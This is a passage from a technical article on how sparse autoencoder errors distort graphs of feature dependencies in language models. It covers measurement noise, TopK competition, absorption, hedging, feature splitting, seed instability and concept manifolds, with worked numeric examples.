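The gap is large, but sparsity alone raises the score. If a penalty left one coefficient in 1,000 nonzero, and the nonzero coefficients were equal in size, each would score about 32, whether or not it reflected a real relation. The joint model has such a penalty, but Song and colleagues mention none for the regression. A lasso on the SAE's activations would be a fairer baseline.

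The guarantee also doesn't cover the reported examples, most of which come from a model with 3,072 features for activation vectors of 768 dimensions. Song and colleagues call the links causal, but all the features belong to one layer, so the arrows show which features predict others, not which features influence others in the computation. The assumption of independent noise is also strong for text, because it rules out any hidden cause that acts on several features at once. If a topic persists through a passage but isn't among the learned features, its effects will appear as links between the features it affects.

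## Edges created by the feature encoder

A concept can create false edges if the dictionary omits it or measures it badly. The nodes of a feature graph are SAE activations, which are only measurements of the concepts that the network represents. Errors in those measurements can add edges, remove them or reverse their sign.

### Noisy activations

In the earlier chain, judges and contracts each have a correlation of 0.8 with legal text and no other connection, so their partial correlation given legal text is zero. Now suppose the legal-text feature has a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70 percent of the variance in its activation comes from the concept and the rest is independent noise. Its correlation with each of the other two falls to $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.67$, but their correlation with each other is still 0.64. The partial correlation between judges and contracts becomes

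$$\frac{0.64 - 0.7 \times 0.64}{1 - 0.7 \times 0.64} = \frac{0.192}{0.552} \approx 0.35.$$

Holding the feature fixed no longer holds the concept fixed, so some of the concept's influence gets through. The true edges also weaken.

| Reliability of the legal-text feature | False edge, judges to contracts | Each true edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
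| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

At a reliability of 0.5, the false edge is stronger than the true ones. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) analyses the same kind of chain and finds that the false partial correlation rises towards the plain correlation as noise grows. Estimation therefore tends to turn chains into triangles, which *Improving Bayesian Network Structure Learning in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2020) also reports for structure-learning algorithms in general.

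Only noise in the variable held fixed has this effect. Independent noise in judges or contracts would weaken their edges without adding any. Independent noise also can't make two unrelated features correlated, so it adds no false edges to a graph of plain correlations, though it can add them to a dependency graph.

One remedy is to subtract the noise variance. *High-dimensional regression with noisy and missing data* (2011) runs the nodewise lasso on covariances corrected for measurement error. In the chain, noise raises the variance of the legal-text feature from 1 to 1.43, and subtracting 0.43 restores the zero. But this correction requires knowing the noise variance, which can't be determined from the activations alone. *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error* (2026) gives two models with the same observed distribution.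 In one, the noise has variance 0.5 and the two outer variables are conditionally independent. In the other, the noise has variance 0.25 and their conditional covariance is 0.06.

*Bayesian Regularization of Gaussian Graphical Models with Measurement Error* (2019) suggests using repeated measurements to estimate the amount of measurement error. For features, SAEs trained from different random seeds might serve as the repeats. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, matched features between such SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M. The activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90. If two measurements are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the correlation between them equals their reliability, so a reliability of 0.90 would make the false edge in the chain about 0.15. The real reliability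 is probably lower, because both SAEs take the same activation vector as input and are likely to share some errors. The median also excludes features without a match.

### Competition under TopK

A TopK encoder makes features compete for a limited number of places. Suppose it keeps exactly $k$ of $m$ equally matched features on every token. The number of firing features never changes, so its variance is zero. That variance is also the sum of every feature's variance and every pair's covariance. If $v$ is the variance of one firing indicator (1 if the feature fires, 0 if not) and $c$ is the covariance of two, then

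$$m\,v + m(m-1)\,c = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{c}{v} = -\frac{1}{m-1}.$$

With five features, every pair has a correlation of −0.25, whatever $k$ is and however unrelated the concepts are.

The same constraint means that the precision matrix does not exist. The indicators sum to the constant $k$, so each one is an exact linear function of the others, and their covariance matrix has no inverse. The dependency graph still exists, but it joins every pair of features, because when exactly $k-1$ of the other features fire, exactly one of the pair must fire.

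Leaving some features out makes the matrix invertible but doesn't remove the problem. Dropping $d$ of the equally matched features gives each remaining pair a partial correlation of $-1/(d+1)$, because the pair and the dropped features share whatever places the rest leave open. Even in a dictionary of 16,384 features, dropping one gives −0.5, while dropping 1,000 gives about −0.001. The lasso hides most of this effect, since the plain correlations are only about −0.00006 and almost any penalty exceeds their magnitude.

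Competition matters more in practice when a few features compete for a few places. Suppose 10 percent of tokens are legal text. On those tokens, 62 of the 64 places always go to the same strong features, and five weaker features compete for the other two. Across the whole corpus, the five have pairwise correlations of 0.22 because they share a topic. When we control for a feature that fires on exactly the legal tokens, their partial correlations are −0.25. A researcher could easily mistake these negative edges for inhibition.

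In BatchTopK, features compete for selection across a whole batch. If five features are equally likely to be selected on each of 1,000 tokens, the correlation between two of them on the same token is −1/4,999, or −0.0002. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this rule and removes that small correlation too. JumpReLU encoders never fix the number of active features. For a TopK SAE, it may be worth re-estimating the graph with a fixed threshold in place of the top $k$ to see which negative edges disappear.

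### Absorption

Absorption happens when one concept implies another. Suppose 25 percent of tokens are legal text and 5 percent are about contracts, and the contract tokens are all legal text. Let the network represent legal text with a direction $u$ and contracts with a direction $v$, perpendicular and of length 1. The activation vector on a contract token is then $u + v$. An SAE can reconstruct every token perfectly in either of these ways:

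| | Faithful | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Legal feature, encoder | $u$ | $u - v$ |
| Legal feature, decoder | $u$ | $u$ |
| Contract feature, encoder | $v$ | $v$ |
| Contract feature, decoder | $v$ | $u + v$ |
| Activation of the legal feature on a contract token | 1 | 0 |
| Activation of the contract feature on a contract token | 1 | 1 |

In the absorbed version, the legal feature's score on a contract token is 1 − 1 = 0, and the contract feature supplies the missing $u$. The activations add up to 1 instead of 2, which halves the sparsity penalty. (If every decoder direction must have length 1, the total is 1.41, still less than 2.) The penalty also falls steadily along the path from the faithful version to the absorbed one, so it pushes training toward absorption at each small step. Shi and colleagues point out that this argument covers one family of solutions and doesn't prove that the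 best possible SAE absorbs.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) ran a toy experiment like the one in *Broken Latents* and saw absorption when one concept implied another, but not when the concepts were independent. They also found it in a Gemma 2 model, where a feature for words that start with S fires on most such words but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction contains some of the starts-with-S direction. When they removed that component, the "short" feature no longer affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

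Absorption turns an implication between two concepts into a negative edge between their features. With faithful features, legal text and contracts have a correlation of 0.40. With absorbed features, they never fire together and their correlation is −0.11. The best-fitting coupling in an Ising model changes from positive infinity to negative infinity.

Partial absorption can make on/off data and activation strengths give contradictory graphs. If the legal feature still fires on contract tokens, but more weakly, the on/off data show a positive link between the legal and contract features. But if the legal feature loses more than 79 percent of its activation on those tokens, the correlation between the two features' activation strengths turns negative.

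Absorption also copies edges from the general feature to the specific one. Suppose a third feature, for formal verbs, fires on 60 percent of legal tokens and 10 percent of others, and whether a legal token is about contracts makes no further difference. The verb feature should have an edge to the legal text feature and none to the contract feature. After absorption, however, only the contract feature indicates legal text on contract tokens, so the verb feature gets a coupling of 2.6 with both. If many specific features had absorbed the same general feature, they would all gain its edges.

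Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs and found absorption in every one, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. The average rate reached about 35 percent of the tokens whose first letter a supervised classifier could identify. They consider this an underestimate, because their measure counts only cases where one absorbing feature dominates. Shi and colleagues note that the measure depends on hand-set thresholds, has no estimated false-positive rate and covers only first-letter spelling. It is therefore uncertain how often absorption affects other kinds of concept.

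### Hedging

Hedging is a different error that occurs when a dictionary is too small. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies an SAE with one feature and two concepts, a common one with direction $u$ and a rarer one with direction $v$. The rarer concept occurs only on tokens that contain the common one, and on a fifth of those. If the feature's direction is exactly $u$, the reconstruction misses $v$ completely on the tokens that contain it. If the direction is $u + 0.2v$, the reconstruction has some error on every token where the feature fires, but the average squared error on those tokens falls from 0.20 to 0.16. Training therefore mixes some of the rarer concept into the feature.

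A feature mixes in a missing concept with the same sign as the correlation between them. The decoder's constant vector already includes each missing concept at roughly its usual level, so the feature adds some of a concept that is more common than usual when it fires and subtracts some of one that is less common. The encoder changes in the same way, so the feature's activation responds to both its own concept and the missing one.

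Hedging, where a feature mixes in part of a concept that has no feature of its own, amplifies the edges that hidden causes create. Suppose two concepts each have a correlation of 0.3 with a third that has no feature, and no other connection. The hidden cause gives them a correlation of 0.09. If each of their features also mixes in a quarter of the missing concept, the correlation between the two scores rises to 0.25. The false edge joins features that hedge on the same missing concept. It is positive if both add that concept or both subtract it, and negative otherwise.

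A large dictionary can have the same problem if too few features are allowed to fire. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data with five concepts, averaging two active per token. An SAE that allowed an average of two firing features recovered all five concepts. When the limit was 1.8, the SAE mixed correlated concepts together, even though its training started from the correct answer. Every concept still has a feature in this case, so the main effect is to exaggerate real edges. With the numbers above, the correlation between the third concept and each of the other two would rise from 0.3 to 0.5.

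Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the mistake. In a larger test with 50 concepts, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to five firing features had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few features to fire.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Requires | One concept that implies another | Any correlation between concepts |
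| Driven by | The pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Affects | The general feature's encoder and the specific feature's decoder | The encoder and decoder of one feature alike |
| Gets worse as the dictionary becomes | Wider | Narrower |

No dictionary width avoids both hedging and absorption. To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 features to each of a range of trained SAEs, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. Hedging fell sharply as dictionaries grew from 128 features to 65,536, but never to zero. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size together, reduce absorption but increase hedging in the small inner dictionaries.

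Shi and colleagues note that a network may itself merge correlated concepts, in which case a mixed SAE feature describes the network correctly. The resulting edges would be accurate for the network but misleading about the concepts in a researcher's labels.

### Feature splitting

Splitting turns one concept into several nodes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that breaks into features for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. The fragments don't have to reflect anything in the network. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on data from two clusters, in which a random dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two.

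If two linked concepts each split into three features, the single edge between them can become nine, each harder to detect. In the earlier example of a dictionary whose features fire on one token in 1,000, two linked features fired together 73 times in ten million tokens, compared with 10 for an unlinked pair. Splitting each feature evenly into three reduces those counts to about 8 and 1, which are much harder to tell apart across billions of pairs.

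The fragments of one concept may also have negative edges between them. On tokens where another feature predicts punctuation with 90 percent certainty, three equally common and mutually exclusive fragments have pairwise correlations of −0.43. These edges correctly show that a comma is not a period, but a reader could mistake them for conflict between separate concepts.

Dictionaries can also lose nodes by merging related concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when this pays (they call it absorption, in a different sense from the one here). Suppose $k$ related concepts are active at once, and each consists of a shared direction plus its own part of length $\alpha$. One shared feature in place of $k$ separate ones saves $k-1$ sparsity charges of $\lambda$ each and adds $\alpha^2 k$ to the reconstruction error. Merging is therefore cheaper when

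$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

In artificial data, this formula predicted the switch to within 15 percent in all 30 cases tested. The penalty used to train the SAE can therefore determine whether a family of concepts appears in the graph as one node or several.

### How far dictionaries differ between training runs

Even with the width and sparsity fixed, a new random seed changes the set of nodes. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in seed (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 copies of one SAE to estimate how often each feature reappears, and also compared several SAE designs (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). Lim and colleagues trained three copies at each of three sparsity levels. All three groups count two features as the same if the cosine between their decoder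 directions is at least 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose also require the encoders to match.

| Source | SAE | Features found again |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | 30% in one other run |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 features | 42% in one other run |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, TopK, 64 firing | 52% in at least 95% of runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, JumpReLU, 58 firing | 62% in at least 95% of runs |
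| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, ReLU, 62 firing | 81% in at least 95% of runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, TopK, 64 firing | 64% in both other runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, TopK, 128 firing | 56% in both other runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, TopK, 256 firing | 3% in both other runs |

The 3 percent figure is an extreme case, since only 21 percent of the features in that dictionary fired often enough to analyse. Agreement generally falls as dictionaries get larger and as TopK SAEs allow more features to fire. ReLU gives the most repeatable features but reconstructs activations less well. BatchTopK is as unstable as TopK, so removing the competition between features once training ends doesn't make the dictionary more repeatable. Longer training helps only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, about 8 percent of features still appeared in almost no other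 run after ten billion tokens of training.

An edge can reappear only if both of its features do. If edges were spread evenly over the nodes and features reappeared independently, at most 9 percent of edges could reappear when 30 percent of features do. In GPT-2 with 64 features firing, the average feature reappears in about 75 percent of runs, so under the same assumptions at most about 56 percent of edges could reappear.

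Instability is less of a problem for the features that matter most. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features fire less than half as often as stable ones and contribute little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. Together, the unstable features cover nearly the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divides that region differently. In an artificial dataset where 20 of 100 concepts shared a two-dimensional plane, SAEs found the plane each time, but a typical feature within it reappeared only a quarter of the time. A graph can't treat such features as fixed nodes, though it may be sound to treat the region they share as a single unit.

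Instability also affects edges between stable features, because a run that divides a region differently changes which other features the researcher holds fixed. An edge should survive if the new features carry the same information as the old ones, but otherwise it can appear or vanish even though the two features it connects are unchanged.

Testing for stability normally means training several SAEs, but Lim and colleagues can predict it fairly well from one. Their classifier uses six simple measurements of each feature and ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for firing frequency alone. The best single measurement is how close a feature's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours, and features in crowded regions tend to be more stable. This complicates estimating a graph, because an encoder is also most likely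 to confuse features whose directions are close together.

### Repeating the graph with other dictionaries

A researcher can train SAEs from several seeds, estimate a graph for each, and compare the edges between matching features. An edge should count as absent from another run only if both of its features are present there. Matching features by their activations as well as their directions helps avoid pairing a feature with one that is only similar, and Lim and colleagues require a correlation of at least 0.5. The Gemma 2 graph described earlier has not been tested this way, because its 30 resamples all use one dictionary. Gemma Scope can't provide the other seeds because, according to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind used a single seed for every SAE in the collection.

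Agreement across seeds doesn't rule out absorption or hedging, since every run minimizes the same loss on the same data. Changing the width and sparsity is more informative because it moves these errors in known directions. An edge that is positive in a narrow dictionary and negative in a wide one is probably due to absorption. An edge that fades as the dictionary grows may have come from hedging, or its features may have split. To tell these apart, one can combine the features that may have come from a split into a single variable that is on when any of them fires, then check whether the edge returns.

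Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer a guide to the sparsity level on which the comparison should centre. In their artificial data, the average overlap between decoder directions was lowest when the SAE allowed the correct number of features to fire. On a Gemma 2 model, the SAEs with the lowest overlap also had the features that best identified known concepts. An edge that appears only when the SAE allows far fewer than the correct number of features to fire is suspect.

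### Comparing the encoder with a slower solver

The encoder computes all its scores in one step, so features with overlapping directions can interfere with each other. Suppose two features have decoder directions with a cosine of 0.3, and a token contains only the first feature's concept, with a strength of 5. An encoder that uses the same directions gives the second feature a score of 1.5. If the second feature's threshold is 1, it fires, and a false positive edge can form between the two features.

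A slower method such as matching pursuit avoids this. It finds the decoder direction that best fits the activation vector, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. On this token, nothing remains after it subtracts the first concept's contribution, so the second feature stays inactive. Recomputing the activations this way with the same dictionary and then re-estimating the graph shows which edges depend on the original encoder.

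The solver can't correct errors in the dictionary. In the absorption example, $u + v$ is one of the decoder directions, so matching pursuit selects it immediately on a contract token and the legal feature still doesn't fire. Hedging also changes the decoder, so the false edges that hedging creates can remain too.

The slower solver does not always give the better answer. In tests on artificial data by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SAEs trained with matching pursuit had the best reconstructions but were worse than several other designs at recovering the true concepts. As the concepts' directions overlapped more, reconstruction improved and recovery got worse, because these SAEs used the overlap to fit the activation vector with the wrong concepts. This is only indirect evidence about applying a solver to an existing dictionary, since those SAEs also learned their directions through matching pursuit.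 A solver that always takes the same number of steps can also reintroduce the competition between features found in TopK, so it is safer to stop once the remaining error is small. If the encoder and the solver give different results for an edge, the only way to find out which is wrong is to read the tokens on which their activations differ.

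## One concept spread over many features

Some concepts would occupy several nodes of a feature graph even if the encoder made no mistakes, because no single direction can represent them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle. A circle needs at least two directions, so one SAE feature cannot represent it. Several features represent it together, and the edges among them connect parts of one concept.

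### Concept manifolds

Researchers call a curved or multidimensional region of this kind a concept manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, maps several in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B by giving the model sentences that differ mainly in one value, such as "They are 40 years old." Ages and temperatures each form a line, years form a helix, and colours form a bowl-shaped surface. The model also uses these shapes. Moving an activation vector along the temperature manifold smoothly changed the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot".

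A manifold's dimension can differ from the number of directions it spans. Specifying a position on a circle takes one number, the angle, but the circle spans two directions. The number of directions determines how many features an SAE needs.

It is less clear how much the extra directions matter in practice. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared 10 ways of locating concepts such as animals, countries and days in four models, then steered the models with samples from each result. Flat regions with an offset from zero worked more reliably than single directions, but much of the advantage came from the offset rather than the choice of directions.

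### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways for an SAE to divide a manifold. In capture, a small fixed set of features fires everywhere on the manifold and spans it. If the manifold spans $k$ directions, there has to be a set $S$ of at most $k$ features for which

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_{i\in S} z_i(x)\,D_i\Big\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

for every point $x$ on the manifold. Here $z_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, $D_i$ is its decoder direction and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error.

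In shattering, each feature covers its own patch of the manifold, and the patches barely overlap. In dilution, several features fire at every point, the set changes gradually along the manifold, and the total number of features is much larger than $k$. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post from the company that did the research, gives the example of temperature in Llama 3.1 8B, where a feature for cold weather fires at one end and one for extreme heat at the other.

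Each pattern should leave its mark on the couplings of an Ising model fitted to which features fire. For a group $G$ of features, Bhalla and colleagues average the signs of the couplings:

$$\rho(G)=\frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\mathrm{sign}(J_{ab}).$$

| | Number of features | Expected couplings | $\rho(G)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About $k$ | Positive, because the features fire together | Near 1 |
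| Shattering | Many more than $k$ | Negative, because the features exclude one another | Near −1 |
| Dilution | Many more than $k$ | Positive between features for the same region, negative between features for distant ones | Near 0 |

They also prove that low reconstruction error implies capture, but only for an idealized solver like the matching pursuit described earlier. The dictionary must contain $k$ features that span the manifold, and the absolute cosine between any two decoder directions must be below $1/(2k-1)$. For a circle ($k=2$) the limit is 0.33, so a single pair of near-duplicate features anywhere in the dictionary violates the condition.

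The proof also allows negative coefficients, whereas SAE activations are normally zero or positive. With nonnegative activations, two features can represent only points in the wedge between their directions, so representing a circle around the origin requires at least three.

### A test on known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data to see when each pattern occurs. They used 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million of these points, allowing between 3 and 25 features to fire.

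They then tried to recover the manifolds from the firing patterns alone:

1. Record which features fire on each data point.
2. Fit an Ising model by maximizing the pseudo-likelihood, which multiplies together each feature's probability given all the others. This resembles the nodewise logistic regressions described earlier, except that each pair shares a single coupling, so there is no need for an AND or OR rule.
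3. Choose the strength of the penalty with the extended BIC, setting $\gamma$ to 0.5.
4. Run Louvain, an algorithm that finds densely connected groups, on the absolute values of the couplings. Features that exclude one another can then join the same group as features that fire together.
5. Check that a few dimensions account for most of the variation in each group's activations.

When very few features fired at once, individual features represented several manifolds and the couplings formed only weak groups. When roughly 8 to 16 features fired, the coupling matrix had clean blocks that matched the true manifolds. When more fired, each manifold was spread over more features than necessary and its block split into pieces.

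The middle range is about where one would expect it, since the eight shapes span 2.6 directions on average and four of them therefore need about 10 or 11 firing features. It is more surprising that the separate capture score peaked at a budget of about 4, rather than at the budget with the clearest couplings. A budget of 4 allows only one firing feature for each manifold present, which is too few to span anything but a line segment.

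This test was also easier than real text. The four manifolds were chosen at random, so the presence of one was almost uncorrelated with the presence of another (−0.02), and nearly any strong coupling between features had to come from within one manifold. In real text, temperatures appear with seasons and colours with clothes. The artificial data can't show whether the method can distinguish features of a single concept from features of two linked concepts.

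### Llama 3.1 8B

For the real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens and analysed those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. None of the designs gave compact capture. Reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as features were added well beyond the number needed to span it, which indicates dilution. On the manifold of years, some features responded to the last digit, firing for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade.

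They then compared five measures of similarity between features: the cosine between decoder directions, the correlation between activations, pointwise mutual information, conditional co-activation (the probability that one feature fires given that another does), and the Ising coupling. A good measure would be high for pairs of features in the same manifold and low for pairs in different manifolds. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the manifolds most cleanly, while cosine and correlation failed.

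The comparison is very small, with three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and three features for each. Only nine of the 36 feature pairs are within a manifold. The researchers had also selected the features using labelled data. More importantly, conditional co-activation is computed from only two features at a time. Since it did about as well as the couplings, the comparison gives no evidence that controlling for other features helped.

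The result suggests that these features were not shattered, because the measure could not have grouped features that never fire together. Such features have a conditional co-activation of zero, the same as many unrelated pairs. Cosine similarity sometimes works, as when Engels and colleagues found their circles by clustering decoder directions. But it is unreliable in principle, because features that capture a plane can be perpendicular, and features on opposite sides of a circle can point in opposite directions.

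The Ising method, applied to a whole BatchTopK dictionary, grouped features for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a manifold nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. These examples show that the method can generate good hypotheses, but they don't establish how many of its groups are spurious.

Bhalla and colleagues are cautious about grouping features after training, which they call a workaround. Many features have mixed selectivity, meaning that they respond to several separate parts of a manifold or to more than one concept, and these features "muddle the co-activation signal". They add that diluted manifolds, unlike captured or shattered ones, don't form well-defined groups in the couplings. They found dilution in every trained SAE, so the method is weakest on the dictionaries people use.

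### Whether couplings remove indirect correlation

Ising couplings are meant to improve on simple co-firing by measuring direct links between features. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, indirect correlations "are factored out by construction", but this is true only for correlations that run through features included in the Ising model, and only if its pairwise form is correct.

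To see why the first condition matters, suppose that 1 percent of tokens involve temperature. Two temperature features each fire on 40 percent of those tokens and never elsewhere. They fire together on 10 percent of the temperature tokens, compared with the 16 percent expected if they were independent on those tokens.

| Features in the model | Coupling between the two (states 0 and 1) |
|---|---|
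| The two, plus one that fires on exactly the temperature tokens | −1.1 |
| The two alone | +4.7 |

Without the third, general feature, the estimated coupling becomes strongly positive, because nothing else in the model can account for both features being silent on the other 99 percent of the corpus. The same pair then looks like part of a captured manifold in one model and part of a shattered one in the other. Any screening step that drops the general feature can cause this reversal.

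The second condition can fail even for a concept as simple as a circle. If three features have directions 120 degrees apart, and the two nearest directions represent each point on the circle, then exactly two features fire whenever the concept is present and none fires otherwise. Each feature therefore fires when only one of the other two does, and stays off when neither or both do. In an Ising model, two neighbours that each raise a feature's odds of firing must raise them further together, so no choice of couplings fits this pattern.

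The appendix cites a theorem by Besag to equate zero couplings with conditional independence, but the theorem assumes positivity, which a TopK encoder violates. Pairwise couplings also don't capture three-way dependence, as in the earlier example with true and negated claims.

Two features can also be directly linked without belonging to one manifold. If a feature for courts and a feature for rulings are conditionally dependent, a correct model should give them a strong coupling. That coupling is a real edge between two concepts, but showing that the concepts are separate requires other evidence, such as the geometry of the group.

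### When to group features first

If the question is how concepts relate, the features of one manifold should be grouped into a single node, or block, before the graph is estimated. Grouping them afterwards can miss edges. In the earlier example, features A and B were identical, so holding either one fixed removed the other's link to a third feature, C. Merging A and B in the finished graph would leave the merged node with no edge to C. If they form a block from the start, neither is held fixed while the other is tested, and the block has an edge to C.

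Grouping may also make the nodes more repeatable. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs, individual features matched poorly, but the SAEs' activations on inputs from one manifold lined up well. The SAEs captured the same shape but divided it differently among their features.

An edge between two blocks means that the blocks are conditionally dependent given all the other blocks. In the Gaussian model, two blocks $G$ and $H$ have no edge when every precision-matrix entry that links a member of $G$ to a member of $H$ is zero. The lasso penalizes these entries one by one. A group lasso instead penalizes them together, with

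$$\lambda\sum_{G<H}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in G}\sum_{j\in H}K_{ij}^2},$$

which tends to keep or remove all the entries for a pair of blocks at once.

A block edge can come from the presence of a concept or from its value. Suppose a feature for weekend plans fires on 7 percent of tokens about Friday, on no tokens about other days, and on 1 percent of all remaining tokens. If the seven days are equally common, it fires on 1 percent of day tokens overall, the same rate as elsewhere. A block variable that records only whether any day feature fires would have no edge to weekend plans, even though that feature depends strongly on which day it is. Finding such links requires keeping each day feature's activations separate within the block. For questions about Friday alone, it is better not to group the days.

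When Louvain groups features by their couplings, it tends to put strongly coupled features together, so the strongest edges between separate concepts are the most likely to disappear inside a block. A group therefore needs evidence beyond the couplings, such as activations that trace out a simple shape or labelled examples that fall along that shape in order. It is also safer to form the groups on one set of texts and estimate the graph on another, so that a chance pattern in one sample doesn't shape both the nodes and the edges.

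### Building blocks into the dictionary

The alternative is to train a dictionary whose units are already multidimensional. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, first work out why ordinary SAEs break up such concepts. If only one feature can fire for a circle, reconstructing every point to within 10 percent of the radius takes 16 directions, even with negative activations allowed. Halving the error takes 32. If two features can fire together, two directions are enough for an exact reconstruction. In general, for a concept that spans $d$ directions with only $k<d$ features firing at once, the number of directions needed grows at least as fast as

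$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $t$ is the length of the concept's vector and $\varepsilon$ is the error.

The usual sparsity penalty also encourages spreading one concept over many features, even when enough features can fire to reconstruct it. Take a point of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular directions. Reconstructing it from those two takes an activation of about 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total, while a third feature that points straight at it needs only 1. Adding the third feature therefore lowers the loss, although the first two already span the plane. This could seriously harm the rest of the dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) warns that an SAE may cover one manifold with many features, leaving fewer for rarer concepts. A concept left without a feature becomes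 a hidden cause in a feature graph.

Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE gives each unit a group of several decoder directions. The encoder computes a score for every direction, keeps the groups with the longest score vectors, and sets the rest to zero. This selection does not penalize using more directions within an active group, but a separate penalty shrinks the group's reconstruction map so that the group can use fewer dimensions than it has available.

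An experiment on GPT-2 compared 4,096 groups of six directions with three kinds of ordinary SAE that had the same total number of directions. Each baseline figure is the best result from any of the three.

| | Subspace-aware SAE | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption of first-letter features | 11.3% | 25.3% |
| Absorption across ten families, such as weekdays and colours | 23.9% | 46.4% |
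| Accuracy in predicting the family member, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Model performance preserved after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of firing predictions from a written description | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Part of the gain on families may come from the scoring, which counts a whole group as one unit but counts an ordinary SAE's features separately. With groups of two directions instead of six, family absorption rose to 43.4 percent, close to that of the best ordinary SAE. The first-letter test scores individual directions for every model, so the scoring is less likely to explain the improvement on that test.

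In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested the same principle on artificial manifolds. Their blocks recovered 93 to 97 percent of each manifold's variance, while a TopK SAE recovered about 53 percent. A related method from *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which divides activation space into low-dimensional regions, recovered only 38 percent because it treats each activation as a point in one region, even though several concepts may be present at once. In the image model DINOv3, blocks used two to four dimensions on average, even when they had 16 available.

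These blocks also separate a concept's presence from its value. The length of a block's activation vector shows how strongly the concept is present, and its direction shows where on the manifold the input lies. The individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, because rotating the directions within a block leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Rotation can therefore create or remove an edge to a single coordinate without affecting whether there is an edge to the whole block.

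A learned group is only an estimate of a concept. One group in Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 dictionary responds to days, months, years and seasons, in separate regions of the same subspace, so a graph with groups as nodes could not show an edge between months and seasons. Their recovery proof covers a single concept in isolation, not activations that contain several. Keeping exactly 20 groups on every token makes the groups compete, as features do under TopK. Their Mistral 7B version avoids this after training by applying a threshold to the length of each group's score vector.

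## Hierarchies and features with several parents

Blocks suit features that describe different parts or values of one concept. A poodle feature, however, is a special case of a dog feature. A flat dictionary lists the two as separate entries, and an undirected edge between them doesn't show which is more general. A feature can also be a special case of two others. For example, a feature for case citations might fire only where the features for legal text and numbers both fire.

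### Why separate edges miss a joint requirement

Two versions of the citation feature in an Ising model with states of 0 and 1 could each have a coupling of 7 with legal text and 7 with numbers. They differ only in their fields, which are −10 and −4.

| Which of the two other features fire | Chance that citations fires, field −10 | Chance that citations fires, field −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.005% | 1.8% |
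| One | 4.7% | 95% |
| Both | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The first version needs both features, while the second needs only one. But their dependency graphs would have the same two edges with the same weights, because a dependency graph shows couplings and not fields.

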